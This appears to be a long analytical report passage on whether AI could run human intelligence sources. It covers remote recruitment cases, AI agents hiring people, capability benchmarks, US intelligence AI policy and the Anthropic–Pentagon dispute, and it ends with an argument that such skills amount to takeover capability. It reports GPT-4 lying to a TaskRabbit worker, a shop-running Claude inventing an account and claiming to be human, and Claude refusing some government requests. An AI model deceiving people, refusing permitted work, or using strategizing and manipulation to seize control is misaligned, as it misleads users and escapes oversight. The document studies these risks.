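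Two Ukrainian cases began on Telegram. UA.News' *Russian agent sentenced to 15 years for setting fire to Ukrzaliznytsia equipment* (2026) describes an unemployed man in Cherkasy who set fire to railway signalling equipment and filmed the blaze to show his handler. According to UNN's *Prepared sabotage on the railway near Kharkiv*, Russian officers noticed a mechanic because he had posted anti-Ukrainian comments. They directed him from Russia but had to deliver materials by drone.

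| Case | What happened | Recruit's sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Romania, 2024 | The authorities caught him before the arson | 6 years |
| Estonia, 2025 | He carried out both arsons, and police caught him in Italy | 6½ years |
| Kharkiv, Ukraine, 2025 | The security service caught him before any explosion | 15 years |
| Cherkasy, Ukraine, 2026 | He carried out the arson and was caught later | 15 years |

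Two of the four plots failed, but that is not a reliable failure rate, because court cases cover only the people the authorities catch. Two Ukrainians suspected of attacking a Polish railway line in November 2025, for example, escaped to Belarus. In addition, the Ukrainian accounts come from the country's security service, which has an interest in advertising its successes.

The cases do show that some people will commit serious crimes for a voice on a phone. Daniela Richterova, who studies intelligence at King's College London, told DW that recruiters often look for vulnerable people who need money and will not ask many questions. Losing recruits like these does a government little harm, so their handlers can ignore half the duties in the table. They set a task, ask for a video and pay. They don't have to notice that the recruit is frightened, and they have no plan for getting him home.

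An AI could probably have written most of Dios's messages and booked the flights. Handling the pharmacist is a different problem. Their value comes from a job that few people have, so the handler cannot replace them with whoever answers the next advertisement.

Ukraine may have run a longer remote relationship. Censor.NET's *In St Petersburg, Ukrainian national has been sentenced to 15 years* reports a Russian court's finding that a man corresponded with Ukrainian security officers for a year, from May 2023, and blew up or burned three electrical transformers for cryptocurrency. The court says he pleaded guilty. Russian courts are unreliable on such matters, but if the account is true, a year of messages and two attacks ten months apart would be closer to handling than anything Dios did.

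### AI agents that hire people

AI systems have also begun to give people tasks. The first famous case was in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. Testers had the model ask a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out software. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. A researcher carried out steps that the model could not do, so the test is better evidence that GPT-4 was ready to lie than that it could hire someone unaided.

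In February 2026 a marketplace called RentAHuman opened for this purpose. People list their location, skills and hourly rate, and software can search for them, book them and pay them from a digital wallet, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*.

*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined all 303 job listings publicly visible two weeks after the launch. Ninety-nine came through channels built for software. One account posted 20 jobs, typically 28 seconds apart. An account called "Clawdia" advertised for someone to deliver an item to a particular person in Barcelona at an exact time. Another advertised for a designer to make it a robot shell, with the explanation "I need a body." A third system had workers call a public library and send the answers to an address where a program could collect them.

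A person could have been behind any of these accounts, since humans can use software channels too. The workers had no way to tell whether one was. The site labelled the hirer as human in 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 that came through software channels.

Many people wanted the work, but workers had filled only 0.8% to 2.4% of the places on offer, depending on which of the paper's figures is right. One of the researchers applied for a job following an Instagram page, followed it and sent proof, but nobody accepted the application or paid.

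By the end of May, the site had only a few more jobs. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) found 779 genuine task listings, but hirers had already cancelled 404 of them. Nearly half involved doing something in the physical world, and 31% required proof of the worker's identity. Only 72 were labelled as having an agent or bot as the hirer, and those came from 20 account names. Two rival marketplaces had one listing in total. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, warns against generalising from the early RentAHuman findings until other researchers have repeated them on other sites and at other times.

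RentAHuman's live projects include data collection for robotics companies and a laundromat with an AI manager, according to its profile at Y Combinator, the start-up investor that backs it. The profile is promotional and gives no results.

AI agents can advertise for human help, and people will apply, but there is little public evidence of completed work. Hiring people this way would still help conceal the purpose of the work because, as Mehta and Deshkumar point out, workers see only their own task. Someone who photographs a gate for $10 has not agreed to betray anybody, and nobody has had to win their trust. The pharmacist, by contrast, knows what is at stake and must decide every week whether to continue.

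### Staying consistent for months

The best-known measure of how long a job AI can do is the time horizon from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes in half of its attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

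A time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long a model can work alone, so a 27-hour horizon does not show that a model can run a source for a day or that it will manage months in a couple of years. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states this distinction directly and adds that models usually finish much faster than people do. METR also built the measure on self-contained tasks with clear instructions and results that software can check, and it found that models did worse on messier work.

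Handling a source is very messy work. It is mostly short tasks, such as answering a message or arranging a payment, and a current model could do nearly all of them. METR would not count a thousand separate one-hour tasks as one thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time. A handler's tasks can't be divided up that way, because the right reply to "I can't talk this week," for example, depends on what the source said in March and whether the last payment arrived.

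A 50% success rate also means something different here. A model that fails to write a program can try again, but a message that exposes the source cannot be unsent. Suppose an AI handler sends the pharmacist 200 messages in a year, and each has a 0.5% chance of containing a mistake that ends the relationship. (These numbers are invented.) Then:

chance of lasting the year = (1 − 0.005)²⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

If the chance of such a mistake falls to 0.1% per message, the relationship has an 82% chance of lasting the year. Human officers make mistakes too, but nobody has published how often.

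AI models do worse on the newer METR tests that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff did not find a single AI-designed evaluation useful, and that models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither task has much to do with spying, but deciding whether a source is frightened or bored also takes judgement that no program can mark.

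Figures from real workplaces are lower than METR's as well. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that agents reach 80% reliability only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Some of the gap arises because METR times people new to a project, who take longer over the same task than a company's own staff. Progress does not appear to have stalled, since OpenAI's figure for two-to-four-hour tasks had doubled since March.

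Trials that leave an AI agent in charge of something for weeks are closer to the handler's job. In Project Vend, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The model searched for suppliers, set prices and talked to customers, while people from Andon Labs did the physical work. The shop lost money. Anthropic staff talked the model into giving discounts. When one of them pointed out that nearly all its customers were staff, it announced an end to the discounts but brought them back within days. It once told customers to pay into an account it had made up. Around 1 April it claimed to be a person and promised to deliver orders wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

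Anthropic repeated the trial later that year with newer models and better tools, and the shop mostly made a profit. Customers could still manipulate it. When the Wall Street Journal tried a version in its newsroom, reporters persuaded it to make everything free.

Those models are about a year old, and current ones would probably keep better accounts. But a case officer would worry about the way the shop's manager changed its story, forgot its decisions and gave in to people who kept pushing. A source who wanted more money would push too, and a pharmacist might stop writing for good if the handler suddenly mentioned a blue blazer.

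### Sources who lie

Mulligan argues that AI supplies the good memory and storytelling talent a fabricator used to need. A source could have a language model write plausible reports that fit the office they work in and everything they have said before. Someone who has an important-sounding job at a ministry but has never had access to secrets could do the same to earn extra money. Anyone can now make convincing false photographs and documents, which used to require the help of an intelligence service. Mulligan thinks some sources may already be doing this, though his argument is based on what the technology makes possible, not on known examples.

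This weakens one of the handler's ordinary checks. People who invent things tend to contradict themselves, so a long run of consistent reports used to count in a source's favour. It should count for less if a machine can keep an invented story consistent. Checking reports against outside evidence still works as long as that evidence is sound. Mulligan imagines a country that makes ten fake phone calls for every real one, to confuse anyone listening. He uses the example to show why human sources will become more valuable, since a person on the inside may know which calls are real. But the fake calls would also make it harder to test that person, because an intercepted call that confirmed the pharmacist's report might itself be fake.

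AI can also help the service detect lies. Mulligan cites a system that used facial movements, gaze and head position to tell liars from truth-tellers with 98% accuracy in a laboratory. He expects it to do worse in the field, which could mean many more false accusations. Suppose a service has 200 sources, of whom ten are fabricators. If the system is right 98% of the time for both groups, it catches about ten fabricators and wrongly accuses about four honest sources. If it is right 80% of the time, it catches eight and wrongly accuses 38. The system also needs a good view of the source's face, which a handler who works by text does not have.

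Mulligan also suggests using small drones to check that sources work where they claim to and live as they say they do. He would have an AI system deal first with "walk-ins", people who turn up at an embassy offering secrets. Most are lying, disturbed or sent by a hostile service, and officers who meet them reveal their faces. But so many spies are volunteers that a service could lose some of its best sources if the system turned away genuine ones.

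Double agents, who pretend to spy for one service while working for another, are harder to catch than fabricators because they have professional help. Tarvia's security service could arrest the pharmacist, offer a choice between prison and cooperation, and then write the reports itself. Much of what it sent would be true, because a double agent has to be believable. The service could instead deceive the pharmacist by letting false papers reach the pharmacist's desk, and a lie detector wouldn't help because the pharmacist would believe the reports were true.

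An AI handler might be especially vulnerable to this kind of deception. The models that gave weight to impossible statistics in a workplace chat would have trouble with a professional opponent who forged hospital records. Human officers can be fooled too, but each has different blind spots. If one model handled a hundred sources, Tarvia could use a single double agent to learn which claims the model accepted and how it responded, then use the same tricks in the other cases Tarvia knew about.

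### When a source learns the handler is a machine

SCSP warns that a source who discovered they had risked their life for a machine might feel betrayed, suffer psychological harm and stop cooperating. No public experiment has tested this.

RentAHuman suggests that many people don't mind working for software, at least on an errand. The volunteers who chatted with an AI for a week before installing an app mostly accepted its excuses when it slipped up. The pharmacist, however, has relied on the handler's promise of help if everything goes wrong, which an errand doesn't involve. If the machine is acting alone, there may be nobody to keep that promise. If a government backs the machine, the promise may still be good, and the pharmacist might prefer a handler who is always available to one who is often busy.

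The pharmacist would also wonder what else was untrue. People in the quiz experiment trusted an AI less after catching it in a wrong answer, and discovering that a friend does not exist is much more serious.

SCSP says some sources may need direct contact with a human officer in any case. That would avoid the worst of the shock, but it again exposes the officer to cameras on the street.

### How AI exposes officers and sources

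Following a trained case officer used to take several teams of people, vehicles and a lot of waiting, so only the most capable services could do it regularly. Mulligan describes how AI reduces the effort. Cameras outside the homes and offices of suspected officers, and at stations and airports, record where they go. Software recognises their faces and learns their habits. If an officer passes somebody in the street, the system can assess whether the two might have exchanged something, identify the other person and start tracking that person too.

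The recordings also last. An officer might leave a package for a source to collect a week later, so that nobody sees them together. A human watcher would have to be there both times to connect them, but software can search months of stored video for everyone who visited the spot and then look for anything odd about their movements. This can expose the source even if the officer made no mistakes that day.

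Even switching off a phone attracts attention, according to SCSP, because a sudden silence stands out in a city full of signals. SCSP also reports that the FBI puts this kind of surveillance in its highest risk category, and that the Justice Department's inspector general called the bureau's response "disjointed and inconsistent".

Mulligan doubts that any system could tell from pictures alone whether someone throwing a paper cup on the ground is littering or is a case officer leaving a message. Scores of people drop cups in every city every day, and nearly all of them are littering. If a hundred people a day did so in Tarvia's capital, the security service would have 36,500 cups a year to examine, of which perhaps two or three would be messages.

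However, the service could easily examine every cup dropped by someone it already suspected. Mulligan concludes that an officer's cover, the false account of who they are and what they do, will matter more, and that services will want more officers who don't pose as diplomats. He also expects small slips to become more dangerous, since software may notice behaviour that a tired human watcher would miss. In a footnote he wonders whether the system could pay passers-by a small fee to look at a suspicious piece of rubbish, a service similar to the one RentAHuman sells.

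SCSP is gloomier than Mulligan, and says that in some places the old methods are becoming nearly impossible to use safely. The two disagree less than they seem to. Mulligan's limit protects an officer whom nobody suspects, but an officer without good cover is one of the few whose cups the security service will pick up. SCSP worries that few officers will stay unsuspected for long, because software can match a new false name to an old photograph, or connect a harmless trace from years ago to a secret meeting today.

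A remote handler avoids the cameras but leaves other records. Anthropic discovered the attempt to recruit people in Syria because the user did so much of it through Claude. The source is worse off than the handler, because the evidence stays with the source. In both Ukrainian railway cases, the handler stayed out of reach, while investigators seized the phone the recruit had used to talk to him.

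## What governments have given AI to do since 2023

No government has said publicly that it lets AI run a source like the Tarvian pharmacist. Since 2023, intelligence services have mostly had AI read, translate, sort and draft, while people made the decisions. The services have also been giving AI more secret material, and the United States has replaced its most detailed rules on the subject with looser ones.

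### From a search tool to classified networks

In September 2023 Randy Nixon, who ran the CIA's open-source division, told Bloomberg that the agency was building its own version of ChatGPT for US intelligence agencies. The tool would search public material, summarise it, answer follow-up questions and give the source of each answer. It took over finding and condensing documents, while analysts still decided what the documents meant.

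The next step was to use a model on secret material. In May 2024 Microsoft told Bloomberg that it had put OpenAI's GPT-4 on a cloud system with no internet connection for US intelligence agencies. The model could read an agency's files but could not learn from them, to prevent a fact from one officer's question from turning up in an answer to another officer. The tasks were much the same as before, and analysts still made the judgements.

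President Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI in October 2024. AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* gives its full title, which covers both using AI for national security and fostering AI's "safety, security, and trustworthiness". An accompanying White House framework barred agencies from removing humans from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, and from sending out intelligence reports based solely on AI output without warning the reader. It also required agencies to have a lawful and justified reason before using AI to infer a person's emotional state, which software for case officers would do routinely.

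In 2025 companies began to offer versions of their models built for classified work, which ordinary models often refused. According to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an opinion piece, court records describe Anthropic's Claude turning down some government requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material about violence. Analysts who study armed groups routinely handle such material. Anthropic responded by announcing Claude Gov in June 2025, which it described as refusing less often when given classified information.

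Some bigger ideas were still at the research stage. In December 2025, *Studies in Intelligence* published *Emergent Intelligence*, an article on spycraft in the AI era by a retired CIA officer and two of the agency's strategists. Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen (2025) acknowledge that their concepts depend on substantial advances in AI's ability to analyse and combine large, varied datasets, but they want the research to start anyway.

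### The CIA's first AI-written report

On 9 April 2026, Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, gave the fullest public account of the agency's use of AI. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* reports that the CIA had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. The projects included data processing and translation, according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*.

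The number of projects is a poor measure of progress. Defense Daily's *CIA Closely Examining Artificial Intelligence But Not Ready To Buy In*, an older article, reported more than 100 pilot projects at a time when the CIA wasn't willing to let AI help with decisions because it didn't understand why the software produced the answers it did. A threefold increase could mean that the CIA now lets AI help with decisions, or only that it has bought more software for tasks such as translation.

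The CIA has said almost nothing about its AI-generated report, and news accounts describe it differently. Defense One says only that the agency used AI to generate the report, while Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) says no human was involved. Somebody presumably chose the subject, gave the system its files and decided whether to send the result to anyone. The CIA hasn't said what the report was about, which model wrote it, what the model could read, whether an analyst checked it before it went out, or whether it turned out to be right.

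An AI-written intelligence report could be anything from a daily summary of shipping at Tarvia's main port to a judgement on whether Tarvia will invade its neighbour. Current models could do the first quite well. The second would be much more impressive, and Ellis's remarks don't show that the CIA has tried it. The 2024 framework still applied at the time, so a report based solely on AI output should have carried a warning, but the CIA hasn't said whether this one did.

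Ellis also said that within a couple of years, AI "coworkers" in all the agency's analysis software will sort incoming material, point out trends, edit drafts, check them against tradecraft standards and help write key judgements, with people reviewing the results. Within a decade, he expects officers to manage teams of AI agents and the CIA to treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner".

He insisted that the coworkers "won't do the thinking for our analysts". That is hard to reconcile with having the coworkers draft key judgements, the main conclusions of an assessment and often the only part a busy minister reads. An analyst who starts from a draft judgement that Tarvia is bluffing has to find a reason to disagree with it. Sorting also involves some thinking, because an analyst can't weigh a report the software never showed them.

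### Faster buying and looser rules

On 5 June 2026 President Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum and its related guidance. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) said the memorandum was outdated, burdened agencies with "ideological mandates" and made them dependent on single suppliers. Its replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), tells agencies to get the most advanced models to their staff without delay and to buy them from several companies.

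It also requires agencies to make sure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system they depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that show a repeated "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policy, though they can grant waivers of up to a year.

The new memorandum bans unlawful surveillance and the use of AI to censor speech, and makes commanders and agency heads accountable for respecting civil liberties. It has no list of prohibited uses like the one from 2024. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, from the privacy group EPIC, says the memorandum pays "lip service" to rights and gives agencies little guidance on how to protect them. That criticism seems fair of the published text, but Trump also ordered a separate governance policy and a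 classified annex, both due within 90 days, and the annex at least could contain rules that outsiders will never see.

Neither the memorandum nor the CIA has specified how much a human must do. In a speech on 30 June, which the agency published as *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* (2026), John Ratcliffe said that "only people can decide which path to follow". He also said that the CIA would take "smart risks" with AI and correct course as it went, because no approach is free of risk. Buying new technology for the whole agency used to take up to two years, plus at least nine months for a security assessment. The CIA now aims to complete most purchases within six months, and it made nearly 400 in the six months before the speech.

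The Pentagon has been more specific about the human role in selecting targets, and is reducing it. According to a Bloomberg report carried by Insurance Journal (2026), the Pentagon's revised principles envisage letting AI initiate an action while a human monitors it, whereas previously a human took the first step. The change matters because the human would no longer need a reason to start the action, but would have to notice a reason to stop it in time.

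By autumn the CIA, the National Security Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency were reorganising around AI (Collins, 2026, *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI*). In October Jay Clayton, who as director of national intelligence oversees agencies that use AI in secret, also took charge of AI policy at the White House (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*).

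In November the CIA and at least two other agencies discovered that hackers had broken into an unclassified system the agencies use for open-source analysis. Officials believe the hackers used an AI tool, according to WSOC-TV's *Hackers breach CIA’s unclassified computer system* (2026). The breach did not affect the agencies' classified systems, which generally have no connection to the internet. The kind of isolation Microsoft built in 2024 protects secrets, but it can't protect a tool that has to read foreign websites.

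### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War) started using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. That September, the department insisted on being allowed "all lawful uses" of the model. Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

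Anthropic had different reasons for the two limits. It thought current models were too unreliable to select and attack targets without human involvement, so it might change its position if models improved. It objected to mass surveillance on privacy grounds, and more capable models would make that problem worse. A "lawful" use can still involve a lot of surveillance, because US agencies can buy large amounts of commercial data about Americans without a warrant, though until recently nobody had the staff to read it all.

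The Pentagon mainly argued that commanders must be able to rely on their software. It considered a model that might refuse a lawful order during an operation a liability, however good its developer's motives. It also argued that elected officials and the courts should decide what the military may do, and that a supplier shouldn't have a veto. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the military makes operational decisions. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* quotes him as saying that the exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas" instead.

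Both limits were narrow. While the two sides argued, the Pentagon was using Claude within Maven to rank targets in Iran, and commanders made the final choice. The practical question was therefore what would happen if the government later wanted to take commanders out of that decision, or to use the same capabilities against its own citizens.

Talks collapsed in late February 2026. Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's products, and on 4 March the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally used for foreign adversaries. It stops defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. The Pentagon relied on two different laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court:

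| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| What counts as a risk | Mainly sabotage or subversion by an adversary | Anyone who could deny, disrupt or manipulate the technology |
| Ruling | August 2026: designation unlawful | September 2026: designation lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic for criticising it, and had no real basis for thinking that the company would sabotage its model. The Washington appeals court had "no quarrel" with that conclusion, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But it held that the second law depends on what a company does, not why. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that, because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, the Pentagon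 could reasonably fear that the company would stop the model from performing tasks the Pentagon considered necessary and authorised by contract.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her view that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Her argument has some force, because a buyer who knows about a restriction can plan around it or choose another product, which isn't possible with hidden sabotage. The majority's reading also seems to make every software company a risk, since they all decide what their products will do.

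On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same panel or the full appeals court. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now both rulings stand. The Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems, but the Washington ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

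Ellis seems to have concluded that the CIA needs more suppliers. Without naming Anthropic, he said in April that the agency "cannot allow the whims of a single company" to constrain it. Having several suppliers makes it easier to replace a model that refuses a task, and it weakens any limit that only one company insists on.

The new memorandum goes further and restricts what companies can do after a sale. This protects an operation from a developer that changes its mind. But if a developer discovered that a model deceived its users in certain situations, it would need the government's approval to make a significant repair. The government would then have to judge the danger itself, even though it hadn't trained the system.

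### Britain, Israel and China

MI6 has described uses much like the CIA's. In September 2024 Moore, still head of MI6, and William Burns, then CIA director, wrote in the Financial Times that their services were using generative AI to summarise material, suggest ideas and find important information in large amounts of data. They were also training AI to look for weaknesses in their own operations, which is closer to the work of case officers. In December 2025 Moore's successor, Blaise Metreweli, said that MI6 officers must be as comfortable with lines of code as with human sources, and Ratcliffe said almost exactly the same thing six months later.

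British officials have also paid for research on what happens when AI-assisted analysis reaches decision-makers. A 2024 study by the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, found that AI could help analysts but could also add to the uncertainty already in intelligence. It recommended training senior officials to interpret AI-assisted analysis. This is a sensible priority, because a minister who misreads "likely" in an analyst's assessment will probably misread it when AI has been used too.

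Israel's military says its systems help analysts, who must examine each target independently. As with Lavender, the most detailed evidence comes from journalists. In March 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence unit, had been training a language model on a huge collection of intercepted Palestinian conversations. The aim was a chatbot that could answer questions about people under surveillance. The model was meant to learn from the intercepts, unlike Microsoft's isolated GPT-4, which read secret files without learning from them.

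In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after the Guardian reported that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. This is the kind of loss of service the Pentagon says it fears. The case shows how much power a supplier can have over an intelligence agency that rents its computers. It also shows that this power can be useful, because no Israeli court or minister had stopped the practice.

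China's intelligence services publish very little about their use of AI. In November 2024 President Xi Jinping agreed with President Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but nearly all intelligence work falls outside that agreement. Researchers have had to rely on indirect evidence. In 2025 the security company Recorded Future used patents, contracts and articles to argue that China's military had adapted Chinese and foreign language models for intelligence work. A 2024 study of Chinese military journals by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that experts were worried about poor data and untrustworthy systems. These sources indicate what the military wants and what concerns its experts, but not how well the software works.

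SCSP says that China and other rivals are already moving to use AI in human intelligence, and that the United States should expect them to start using it to find recruits among American officials. Anthropic caught Chinese operators using Claude to build files on people and draft messages to them, which is better evidence for the first claim, at least for those two tasks.

### How much the adoption record proves

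The record is good evidence that AI is useful to intelligence services and that access to it is growing. Busy organisations with strict security rules don't keep buying and isolating models for years if they get nothing from them. In 2023 the CIA was planning a chatbot for public documents, and by September 2026 it was giving officers advanced models and expecting to find more uses as it combined them with real data, according to MeriTalk's *CIA Seeks More Technical Workforce for China Tech Race*.

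The public record is much weaker evidence about whether AI can do an intelligence officer's whole job. Nearly all the tasks it covers are parts of a job, and a person decides what to do with the result. No service has published the measurements that would settle the matter, such as the error rate of AI-written reports compared with human ones. The CIA's purchasing figures measure how fast it signs contracts rather than how well the products work.

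The CIA's hiring also suggests that it does not expect AI to recruit and run spies soon. Ellis said in September that the agency was bringing in its largest class of operations officers for 20 years. But officers take years to train, and the agency may simply be hedging. Ellis also said that he wanted an "elite" and "minimal" workforce in five years, which suggests that he expects AI to replace some staff.

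Secrecy could be hiding more advanced uses, since intelligence services would have good reason not to announce it if an AI were talking to their sources. They also have reasons to exaggerate, because a story about AI coworkers may attract engineers and money, and worry China. Officials' assurances that humans will always decide are as hard to check as their claims about what AI is doing, and deserve the same skepticism.

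### Who answers for a recruit

SCSP has published the most detailed proposal for governing AI in human intelligence. It starts with what counts as collection. Executive Order 12333, the main presidential order on US intelligence work, restricts how agencies collect information about "US persons", mostly citizens and permanent residents. A commercial model may have learned facts about millions of US persons in training. If an officer asks the model about a Tarvian chemist and it mentions the chemist's American cousin, has the agency collected information on the cousin?

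SCSP doesn't settle this, but warns that uncertainty could lead officers to break the rules unknowingly or to avoid useful tools. It thinks some other cases are clearer. A foreigner who chooses to chat with an undercover AI is probably not a victim of interception, just as someone who chats with an undercover human isn't. Using an AI to get into an American's private social media by trickery might require a court order.

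SCSP proposes that if an AI finds it has been talking to an American of no intelligence interest, the agency should delete or mask the records, as it would in a human operation. This works for files but works poorly for a model that has already trained on the conversation, because engineers have no reliable way to remove what a model has learned about one person.

Responsibility is also unclear when an AI's recruitment goes wrong. Suppose an AI recruits the pharmacist, who then invents a report that leads to a disastrous decision, or is caught and executed by Tarvia. The programmer never heard of the pharmacist, the case officer may not understand why the AI chose them, and the agency's director approved the system but not the choice of the pharmacist. SCSP proposes naming in advance an officer or manager who will answer to internal investigators and Congress for the AI's actions.

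Naming someone prevents everybody from blaming the software. But holding a person responsible for something they can't control produces a scapegoat, so SCSP's proposal depends on what it calls meaningful human control. As SCSP defines it, the system must respond to the moral concerns of the people who design and deploy it, and its actions must be traceable to at least one person who understands both what it can do and their own responsibility for the effects. At a minimum, a human would have to make four kinds of decision:

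- the final choice of a person to target
- the formal decision to recruit that person
- giving a source a high-risk task
- any action with significant legal, diplomatic or moral risk

SCSP compares this with current practice, in which junior case officers need a senior officer's approval before launching an operation. The comparison is useful but limited, because a senior officer supervises a few people whose judgement they know, while SCSP also wants one officer to oversee dozens of AI-run relationships. In a hypothetical case with 40 relationships and 15 messages a day in each, reading all 600 messages at one minute each would take ten hours. In practice, the officer would read summaries, probably written by the same AI.

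The AI could work for months with little supervision between choosing the pharmacist and formally recruiting them, while small favours grow into larger ones. By the time the officer gets the form to sign, the pharmacist may already have done things that would be dangerous to admit, and the officer couldn't undo them by refusing to sign. A checkpoint would do more good at the first favour that could get the pharmacist into trouble.

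The last item on the list has a different weakness. SCSP worries that an AI might exploit a target's bereavement or pretend to be in love, and would require a human decision before an action with significant moral risk. But someone has to recognise the risk first, and if that is left to the AI, the safeguard depends on the judgement it is supposed to check. A flat ban on certain methods would be easier to enforce. In AISI's replays of the attack on the software maintainer, an outright prohibition also worked much better than moral hints.

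SCSP would back up these decisions with complete logs, outside audits, reports to Congress and a second officer who looks only for signs that an opponent is exploiting the system. It also wants the AI to be able to explain why it chose someone. Logs are the most dependable of these safeguards because they record what the system did, whereas a model's explanation may not be the real reason. One of SCSP's suggested measures for inspectors, reporting the number of operations, recruits and compliance problems, is less helpful because an agency that counts recruits will tend to get more of them, including fabricators.

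### How deployment could build the missing abilities

A system that starts out drafting summaries could become much more capable of intelligence work through its work, most directly by gaining access to more data. Services normally divide up their secrets, so the Tarvia analyst never learns the economist's name. An AI system that served both the analyst and the case officer could see the secrets available to each, unless engineers limited it to the permissions of whoever was using it.

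Several current policies aim to join up data. Ratcliffe's "data sprint" is meant to standardise the CIA's data and make it easier to combine. Trump's memorandum orders defence and intelligence leaders to set up joint exchanges of data and models that agencies can reach from several separate secure networks. An AI analyst is more useful the more it can read, so managers will face constant pressure to widen its permissions, though these policies don't mean that one model will have access to everything.

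An AI system's authority can grow in a similar way. If officers approve 98% of what a system recommends, their manager will reasonably ask whether the approvals are worth the time. The system may be nearly always right, or the officers may have stopped reading its recommendations. A service could find out by slipping 50 known errors into the queue. If the officers caught only ten, the system would in effect already be making the decisions.

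Training is the least visible route. Every time an analyst corrects a draft, or a target answers one message and ignores another, the service gains an example of how to do the work better. SCSP imagines using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, to make an AI case officer better at recruitment within certain constraints. A model trained this way would learn whatever worked on people, including methods its officers would have forbidden if they had thought of them. It would also practice on real, frightened people, which no model has done in a public experiment.

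No public evidence shows that the CIA trains models on its recruitment files. Under the memorandum, however, agencies may customise models or build their own, and are to share the results across the national security agencies where possible. If an agency trained a model to recruit sources, offices that had never run a source might therefore gain that capability.

None of this would give a model aims of its own, but a model that already had them would no longer need to break in to find the files or learn by trial and error how to use them. People could also misuse the system even if it had no such aims. An officer could use it to pressure a former partner, and a foreign service that stole a copy would get the skill along with any secrets the model had memorised.

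## Whether skill at these jobs amounts to the ability to take power

An AI system that could do the jobs of the Tarvia analyst, the targeting officer and the case officer would be useful to any government. Some people who study AI risk think it would also have much of the ability needed to take power from a government. The claim is about capability, so it could be true of an AI that had no aim of doing so.

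### The argument and its sources

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Governments pay people to predict opponents, find the individuals who matter and direct others in secret, so these skills are part of paid work.
2. An AI that could do nearly all paid work would have these skills.
3. A system that can use a skill for its employer can also use it for other ends.
4. Many copies of the system could work together.
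5. So an AI that could do nearly all paid work would have a large part of takeover capability, the set of abilities that would let AI systems seize control against human resistance.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* lists six "cognitive superpowers" that could help a vastly intelligent machine take control. Two of them, strategizing and social manipulation, resemble intelligence work. Strategizing means forecasting and planning well enough to overcome intelligent opponents, and social manipulation means understanding people well enough to win their support. The other four are hacking, inventing technology, making money and improving the machine's own intelligence.

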